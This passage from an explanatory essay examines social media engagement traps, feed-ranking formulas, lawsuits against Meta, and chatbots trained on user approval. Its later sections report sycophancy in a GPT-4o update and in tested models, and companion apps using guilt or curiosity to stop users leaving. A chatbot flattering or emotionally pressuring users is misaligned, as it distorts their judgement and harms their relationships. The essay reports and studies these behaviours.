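Suppose the TikTok averages described one student, whose well-being would be $0 if nobody on campus used TikTok. When everyone uses it, including her, her well-being is −$24. She would have to be paid $55 to quit alone, so quitting without payment would lower her well-being to −$79. She therefore keeps using TikTok, and anyone who looked only at that choice would conclude that it was worth $55 to her.

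Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to quit. Among students who didn't use the apps, the figures were 83 and 56 per cent. General hostility to phones doesn't seem to explain this, because students in a similar experiment highly valued keeping map apps, even when the alternative was for everyone to lose them. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), by the same economists, reports that when users who wished an app didn't exist were asked why they stayed on it, 40 per cent of those on TikTok and 76 per cent of those on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

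It's less clear how many students are caught in the trap. When the economists asked directly, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, far fewer than would have paid for a four-week shutdown. Some may have wanted a month's break without wanting to lose TikTok for good. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without it, more than would have paid for a shutdown.

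Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Bursztyn and colleagues had told them that the joint shutdown would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up. Those asked about Instagram put the chance of reaching that threshold at about 45 per cent. Students who thought the shutdown more likely would have paid more for it, so these doubts may have made the estimates too low. Other young people may feel similarly. In *How We Became Captives Of Social Media*, Mariani cites a 2024 Harris poll in which about half of Gen Z respondents wished that TikTok, X and Snapchat had never been invented.

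A trap like this doesn't require addiction. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes research at UNSW Business School that also concludes people stay because being off the network is worse than being on it. (The amounts quoted there, $59 and $28, come from an earlier draft of the TikTok study.) Hanson's remedy of giving people ways to control themselves would not help much here, because a student who locks TikTok on her own phone becomes the only one without it.

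The trap also lets companies gain users without improving their product, by making life harder for people who don't have it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which displays texts from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue ones. This makes teenagers with Android phones stand out, and some may want an iPhone for that reason alone. A company can't tell from its number of new customers whether it has made its product better or the alternative worse.

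Some of the harm may predate the ranked feed. Allcott and colleagues describe a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who found that Facebook worsened students' mental health when it spread across US colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed then, so ranking can't have caused this. Because the students at each college got access at about the same time, the study could capture effects on those who felt left out as well as on those who joined, which an experiment that pays scattered individuals to leave can't do.

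### Feeling worse and losing friends

Students can be trapped on Instagram without their friendships being counterfeit. Many of these students stay because their real friends use it to make plans and share news. They might be worse off than they would be without Instagram even if nothing were missing from those friendships.

Mood is also a poor guide to friendship. A man who leaves Instagram may feel calmer but miss an invitation to a friend's birthday, and a woman with a growing audience may feel wonderful while her old friends stop calling. On an objective-list theory, she has lost something important, but a survey of how often she felt happy, depressed or anxious would not detect it.

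At a federal antitrust trial in 2025, Meta's lawyers presented internal data showing that people were spending less and less time interacting with friends on Facebook. Mariani quotes the communication researcher Jeffrey Hall, who says that most of what people now see comes from advertisers, professional creators or the companies themselves. This suggests that entertainment has replaced friends within Facebook. However, Meta had a reason to emphasize this trend, because it wanted to convince the court that Facebook had become much like its competitors. The figures also don't cover conversations that moved to other apps or time people spend together in person.

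The experiments so far don't show whether people would go back to spending time with their friends if the whole group left Facebook at once. Someone who quits by herself for six weeks may have nobody to spend the extra hour with, because her friends are still using it. Researchers could pay whole sports teams or dormitories to leave together, then ask members a few months later how often they had met. If they had seen no more of each other than members of similar groups that stayed, it would be hard to argue that the app had been keeping them apart.

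### What the court cases add

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered a case much more serious than the average user's. A 20-year-old woman, identified in court by her first name, Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. The jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

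Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The company says that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google also plans to appeal. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

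US law largely protects these companies from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as endless feeds and videos that play automatically. That focus makes the case relevant to the argument about engagement, but design and content are hard to separate, because an endless feed keeps a child awake only if it shows things the child wants to see.

The verdict is compatible with the small average effects in the experiments. If leaving Facebook improved the mood of one person in 20 by 1.2 standard deviations and didn't affect the other 19, the average improvement would be 0.06 standard deviations, about what Allcott and colleagues found. A jury can examine one person's life in detail and hear witnesses under oath, unlike a survey of 20,000 people. But the verdict doesn't show how many other people are like Kaley, or what would have happened to her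 without Instagram and YouTube. Jurors also rely on the evidence that the two opposing sides choose to present. The harm in this case was to Kaley's mental health rather than her friendships.

Some critics think the scientific case for social media addiction is weak. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who says that "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop using social media even though it is seriously damaging their lives. She doesn't think the word fits the vast majority of users, including children, and argues that reserving it for severe cases makes it easier to hold the companies responsible. Her view also leaves room for the problems that the economists describe, since the woman who watches four videos too many and the student who would pay for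 TikTok to disappear can have those problems without being addicts.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month of its revenue, to settle claims by 47 states that it had deliberately designed features to addict children and hidden this from the public. *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) describes the amount as a maximum. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the agreement ended a week-old trial in Oakland, California. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had started to testify, and lawyers expected to question Mark Zuckerberg.

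The settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict because the jury never decided whether the states were right. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid a small risk of a much larger penalty. The settlement also meant the public heard less testimony about how Meta designed its products. More evidence may emerge from the thousands of similar lawsuits against social media companies.

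Meta also agreed to new safety features, including a "hard cap" on daily time. If the cap applied to every teenager in a school at once, it could weaken the collective trap, because nobody would have to leave alone. But it covers only Meta's apps, and the adults who gave up Instagram in 2020 spent the time they saved on other apps.

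## Does a better measure remove the problem?

If measuring time spent misleads a company, as in Kleinberg's model, an obvious remedy is to measure something closer to what people value. Facebook tried this for friendship in 2018. Researchers have since tested other measures on several social networks, though mostly with politics in mind.

### How a feed puts posts in order

When someone opens Facebook, a program narrows the available posts to a few hundred. It predicts how likely she is to like, comment on or share each one, based largely on what she and similar people did with similar posts. It then multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results for each post. The posts with the highest totals go to the top, with some adjustments so that one person's posts don't fill the feed.

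Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute reconstructs the formula that Facebook adopted in 2018 from company statements and leaked documents. In simplified form, it is:

score = closeness × (weight₁ × chance₁ + weight₂ × chance₂ + …)

Closeness depends on how the user is connected to the person who posted. People at the company decide how many likes a comment is worth when they choose the weights.

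### Facebook's measure of connection

Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would favour posts that started conversations, such as a friend asking for advice. It would also show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg said that talking to people was better for users' well-being than passively watching videos, and that he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook.

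The company had another motive, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared users would eventually leave. The stated motive may still have been real, since friends also get little from a network where their friends have stopped posting.

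Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", and staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz describes how they did it in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries and found that people cared more about who responded to them than about how. Many didn't much value having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Staff also looked at experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, to estimate how much more people would post as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected what would keep people posting.

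A like earned one point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text earned five. A comment, message or reshare with about five different words counted as "significant" and earned 30. Replies to event invitations earned 15 points according to Metz and 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz. Facebook could then halve the total if the people involved were connected only by belonging to the same group, or multiply it by 0.3 if they were strangers.

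Suppose the program has to order two posts for a user, a friend's holiday photograph and an inflammatory article about school uniforms posted by someone in her parents' group. The chances below are invented, and closeness is assumed to be 1 for a friend.

| | Points | Friend's photograph | Article in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 1 | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 5 | 10% | 10% |
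| Chance of a significant comment | 30 | 3% | 12% |
| Chance of a significant reshare | 30 | 0% | 4% |
| Total | | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Closeness | | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The formula ranks the article first, although she is four times as likely to like the photograph. If a stranger had posted the article, it would have scored 1.62 and the photograph would have ranked first. The formula does favour friends, but not by enough to outweigh the points from an argument. It gives 30 points to a comment whether it reads "Congratulations, you both look wonderful" or "You should be ashamed of yourself".

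### What happened to the feed

Facebook got some of what it wanted. The decline in comments slowed, and in most tests more people used the site each day. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to an internal note that Metz describes, people spent more time looking at their feeds.

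But when Facebook surveyed its users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had become worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. He cited a BuzzFeed list about things white people say, which had attracted 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Facebook's own researchers found that reshared posts contained a disproportionate amount of misinformation and abuse.

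Some of these witnesses had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame an algorithm for it. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab described figures showing that articles on abortion, religion and guns were prominent on Facebook, but noted that these articles might have risen without the change. A Facebook spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. A spokeswoman denied that the new measure was a "sea change", since the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

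Nobody can rerun 2018 with the old formula, so the size of the effect is unknown. Facebook tested three versions of the measure on some of its users before launch, and the parties' accounts suggest why those tests might have missed the effect. Goodhart's law would operate here through the parties' incentives, since a party has little reason to rewrite its posts while only a few of its readers have the new ranking, but a strong reason once they all do.

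### Repairing the formula

Facebook changed the weights several times. In 2020 it cut the weight on a reshare from as many as 30 points to 1.5, but kept the weight on comments high. With only the reshare weight changed, the article about uniforms would score 2.13 and still outscore the photograph. Narayanan suspects this change backfired too, because divisive posts reliably get comments, but he says only further leaks could settle the question.

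Facebook also cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and later to zero. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to reports that Facebook had favoured anger, since "love" and "haha" had originally been worth the same five points. Removing the points for anger had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's summary of a Washington Post report.

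Facebook would have had to give up more to make another repair. The program boosted posts that were predicted to keep drawing comments and shares as they passed from user to user. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts also reduced the spread of false ones, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea, but the head of the team wrote afterwards that Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI (meaningful social interactions) two years earlier as a proxy for connection, and now it would not accept a material drop in that number even to reduce the spread of false posts.

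Most of this evidence concerns politics and publishers, and the leaked documents contain much less about whether friends became closer. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, quote an employee who addressed the question in a May 2018 presentation. The employee argued that good ranking leaves almost no downside to accepting a friend request, because a dull contact's posts will rarely appear. Accepting one then means "I might conceivably care about something you share someday" rather than "I care about you". Colleagues disagreed, and the employee acknowledged that people use ranked feeds more than chronological ones. If the argument is right, ranking makes the label "friend" mean less, whatever the weights are.

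### Asking people what they want to see

A company could ask users which posts they want instead of guessing what a comment means. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what difference this would make on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

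The tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17) and made them angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier. Overall, readers wanted to see the ranking's selections very slightly more than the recent tweets (0.06), but they wanted its political selections less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend longer on the site with the engagement ranking, so at least for political tweets, longer use went with a selection that readers said they wanted less.

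Milli and colleagues then re-sorted about 20 tweets for each reader by whether she had said she wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was also more one-sided, because attacks on the reader's own side became rarer while attacks on her opponents stayed about as common.

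This drawback may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets that users wanted equally by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without making the feed more one-sided. They also had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A company with millions to choose from might find polite tweets from the other side that people would be glad to read.

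A study of people's broader values found something similar. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, asked 715 American users of X about their values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to conflict slightly with their values (−0.15). Posts expressing care for others were among those it demoted. In a repeat of the study, the mismatch remained for Democrats but not for Republicans.

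Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to things that didn't, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers had few replies to analyse, so this is a hypothesis. Lowering the weight on all replies might help by discouraging quarrels, but it would also discourage conversations between friends, who use replies to talk to each other on X.

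Surveys can separate the two, but users answer very few of them, so a company has to ask a small sample and train a program to predict what everyone else would say, usually from their behaviour. Facebook did this with its "bad for the world" surveys. Cameron and colleagues also list an internal announcement, titled "Engagement-Based Worth Your Time", about promoting political posts that were worth people's time.

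### Ranking for approval across divides

A different approach, bridging, favours posts that people on opposing sides both find worthwhile. A post that delights one side and enrages the other would rank low, even if it attracted plenty of comments.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of bridging and related ideas, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They built a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, and randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Two alternatives promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also pushed down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fourth added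 posts that defied party stereotypes, and the fifth added news from reliable sources.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. The ranking based on approval from both parties had no clear effect by itself. The clearest effects came from adding news and from promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile ones.

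The companies lost very little user time from these changes. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X suggests that its feed had not been perfectly tuned to maximize time spent. Users reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly in the groups shown extra news or posts that defied stereotypes.

Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The experiment's closest measures of connection were trust and a question about being friends with someone from the other party. The extension worked only on computers, but people mostly use social media on their phones, so the same changes might have a larger effect if a company made them everywhere.

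Earlier experiments with Meta had found no effect on polarization from restoring a chronological feed, removing reshared posts or showing fewer like-minded sources. The result for reshares is notable because Facebook's staff had blamed them for many problems.

### Hiding hostility and feeling lonely

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) measured loneliness in a newer experiment, described in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*. They used a similar extension to hide rude and abusive posts and comments from some of 664 people for six weeks, which cut such material from about 8 per cent of what those people saw to almost nothing. Compared with everyone else's, their symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations and their loneliness by 0.34.

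Hiding the same number of harmless posts at random had no such effect, so the gaps in the feed don't explain it. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users rather than celebrities and organizations. It was clear among people who mainly used Facebook or X, but close to zero among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics rather than friends.

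Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that the filter removed news of other people's lives along with the abuse. If a man writes a furious post about his landlord, the filter may classify it as toxic, and his cousin won't find out that he is about to lose his flat. Aristotle thought that friends share each other's troubles, which is difficult if the filter hides angry posts about them. Most of the hidden political posts that clearly took a side were on the user's side, so some people may have felt that their allies had gone quiet.

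This study was small. Stray's much larger one found no harm to well-being, although one of its rankings moved hostile posts down the feed. That is milder than hiding them, which may explain the difference. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest putting a warning on such posts and letting users decide, or filtering friends' posts more lightly than influencers' posts.

### New failures or useful corrections

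One reading of this history is that every new measure fails in a new way. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which filled the site with misleading thumbnails, then switched to watch time, which has its own problems. Facebook shifted its ranking from time spent to comments, which led to arguments. Sorting tweets by users' stated preferences removed tweets from their opponents, and filtering out abuse may have made people lonelier.

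But a new failure can be smaller than the one it replaces, and some of these failures were avoidable. Facebook's survey had found that people cared most about who responded to them, and that many placed little value on reshares. But the company gave a significant reshare 30 points, and only halved the score for people whose only connection was a shared group. If it had multiplied that score by 0.3, as it did for strangers, the holiday photograph would have ranked first.

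The other reading is that modest corrections work if companies accept a little less engagement. Facebook's change to political and health posts supports this, and so do the small drops in time spent in Stray's experiment. But companies have not always accepted even a small loss, as people who blame incentives would expect. The benefits were also small and mostly concerned politics.

The two readings differ most on what would happen once people started writing for the new measure. In Stray's experiment, politicians and publishers had no reason to change their posts, because very few of their readers had the extension. Stray and colleagues expect a permanent change to do more good than their test did, because people who want an audience would write more constructively. Facebook also hoped that its formula would encourage better posts, but a Polish party responded by making its posts more negative.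 If a program rewarded compassion and personal stories, some people would become kinder in public, and others would learn to make up moving stories. Only a company that adopted such a ranking for everyone could find out which response was more common.

None of these experiments measured whether people saw more of their friends, so there is no result yet for friendship. A company could give two groups of users feeds with different weights for a year, and every few months ask a random sample of each group how often they saw their friends. The answers would be too slow and too few to rank individual posts. But Facebook's formula had only a handful of weights, and a few thousand answers might be enough to choose between two sets of them.

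## Do chatbots trained on user approval repeat the pattern?

A social network can only rearrange what people post, but a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes the reply itself, so its maker can also adjust what a friendly message says. Chatbots are therefore the closest thing so far to a test of how stronger optimization affects friendship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which a third said they had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Far more used general-purpose chatbots for this than apps designed for companionship.

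### How training can reward flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. The model first learns from examples of good replies, then goes through reinforcement learning. It writes replies to a prompt, the training program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval.

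Suppose a man asks whether he was right to miss his sister's wedding after a quarrel. One reply suggests he apologize, and another assures him he did what was best for him. The scores below are invented.

| | Suggests an apology | Takes his side |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of advice | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User approval | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total if approval counts for 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

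Training favours advising him to apologise as long as approval counts for less than a third of the total. Above that, it favours taking his side, even though everyone involved still agrees which advice is better. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily "sycophancy".

Testing before release can also favor flattery, even if nobody trained the chatbot on return visits. OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their ratings and how they use it. A version that flatters people can win the test if they come back to it more often.

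### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI says it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it four days later.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. Some expert testers felt the new version was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update.

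*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail about that test. Four employees said that people preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway. Neither account gives the size of the increase in daily returns, so it is hard to say how much the company would have given up by listening to the team.

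Facebook's staff also saw signs that their measure of connection was promoting the wrong things, but Facebook kept adjusting its formula for years. OpenAI withdrew HH within days because its most vocal users hated it. One of them asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Flattery this obvious annoys people, which limits how much a company can flatter its users.

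Milder flattery remained after OpenAI went back to its March version, GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company went back no further because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, three of whom died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis that would not otherwise have happened.

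In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some people complained that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits often do show this, but HH had also done well on that measure.

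### Which answers people prefer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from seven companies and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one test, the researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. An earlier version of the paper (2025) lists the models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Companies have since released many newer models, which may behave differently.

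The team then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

People in the third experiment who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where participants also wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault in doing so, compared with three-quarters of the others.

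People still rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and those who received them from a chatbot said they were about 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings would teach it to give advice that makes people less likely to mend their friendships.

The experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery, because they had no neutral comparison. Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some participants may have apologized only because it scolded them. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The researchers also measured only what people intended to do, not whether they later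 made up with the other person.

In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply. The reply affected their willingness to make amends about as much as it did for participants who thought it came from an AI, so a flattering friend can do similar damage. But friends usually know something about the other people involved, and may have to see them again. The sycophantic replies were less likely than the critical ones to mention the other person's point of view.

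### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

If chatbots were like Yudkowsky's chocolate bar, people might keep wanting them after they stopped enjoying them. Kirk and colleagues tested this with a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to change how it replies. Their vector made an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, act as if it wanted a relationship by joking, expressing emotions, sharing things about itself and showing interest in the user. They applied the vector at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (no change) to +1 (very warm).

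The 2,028 adults in the survey then each talked to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings fell about 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose 0.19 for the cold ones, narrowing the gap by about 7 points over 19 sessions. A company that relied on first impressions would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth, but it would still pick the version people preferred a month later.

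Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. People who used warm versions of the chatbot were about 6 points sadder on average. Sadness grew over the month in every group, and faster with the warm versions, even as people felt less understood by the chatbot. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the coming loss rather than a growing craving.

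The warm versions also made people about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. If sadness and intentions are good measures of wanting, then wanting and liking diverged somewhat. The researchers scheduled the conversations, so they couldn't see whether people would have talked to the chatbot more often as they enjoyed it less.

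They also looked at individuals, and found that 23 per cent came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That isn't evidence of dependence by itself, because about a quarter of people would show this combination by chance if each person's wanting and liking drifted up or down at random. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When people also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

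Using a warm version of a chatbot for a month, rather than a cold one, made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so even a small average benefit is unlikely. But the participants were ordinary adults who had agreed to join a study, and people who look for a chatbot because they have nobody to talk to might benefit more.

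People liked the moderately warm version, at a strength of 0.5, the most, and liked the warmest one less. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be warmer. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a strength of about 0.3, so companies could have made their chatbots somewhat warmer before users started to like them less.

### Relief from loneliness

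Lonely people do report benefits. One reviewer of an older chatbot wrote, "It's only fun for lonely people but it's fun". In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that almost a fifth of the reviews they collected of Replika, a companion app, mentioned loneliness, and that 89 per cent of those were positive. Reviewers are not typical users, since people who tried the app once and deleted it may not have written a review.

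In one experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points out of 100 among those who talked to the chatbot and by about the same among those who talked to a person. It didn't change significantly in the YouTube group, and it rose in the group that did nothing. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to a person. The human partner was also a stranger taking part in the same paid study, so the result doesn't suggest that a chatbot is as good as a friend.

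In a longer experiment, people talked to a chatbot every day for a week. Their loneliness fell by about 6 points on average during each conversation, and by about as much on the seventh day as on the second. A comparison group that only answered questions about loneliness also became less lonely over the week. De Freitas and colleagues suspect this was because people found the daily questions caring.

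Another experiment compared a caring chatbot with one that helped without showing emotion. The caring one reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and the other by 2.1, mostly because people felt heard by the caring one. These measurements all came from right after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that warm chatbots improved people's mood more than cold ones did during conversations, but this advantage faded and did not lead to better health after a month.

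*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI that also examined whether people saw less of each other. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialized slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or holidays could explain both changes.

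The participants who used ChatGPT most were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Displacement could explain this, but participants chose how long to talk. A woman whose best friend moved away during the study would have had more time for ChatGPT and fewer people to see. OpenAI, in its summary of the research, describes such links as correlations rather than effects. To test whether heavier use causes these outcomes, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, as they did with the voices.

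### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives companion apps a chance to make them stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. Each farewell came after only four exchanges. On five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of the replies used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure.

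They then tested such replies on 1,161 people who had just talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds. People stayed out of curiosity or to argue, not because they expected to enjoy it. In a sample of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. In Kleinberg's model, this is like making a video harder to stop watching without making it better.

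In a final experiment, these tactics also made people more inclined to abandon an app and criticize it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling. The offer to say one more thing kept people longest and provoked few complaints. A company that tested all the replies would probably keep that offer and drop the message in which the chatbot grabs the user by the arm.

The audit doesn't show that anyone designed or trained the apps to do this. A model that has learned from romantic fiction might produce a clinging goodbye without anyone intending it, and users create many of the characters on Character.AI. Still, a company that measures time in the app has little reason to remove such replies.

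The apps differed widely, though not in a way that fits a simple complaint about advertising.

| App | Replies with emotional pressure | Carried advertisements | Sold premium extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

Chai carried advertisements and Replika didn't, but Chai pressured users less often. The evidence from Flourish, the only app with nothing extra to sell, better supports the broader complaint about sellers who earn more when customers stay. But Flourish is also a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter, and we can't tell from a single app which of these differences mattered.

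The way the apps earn money gives their makers a motive to prolong conversations, but it doesn't show which numbers the makers use to choose between versions. Long conversations also don't guarantee loyal customers, since De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have long sessions but lose many of their users over time.

### Whether a chatbot could be a friend

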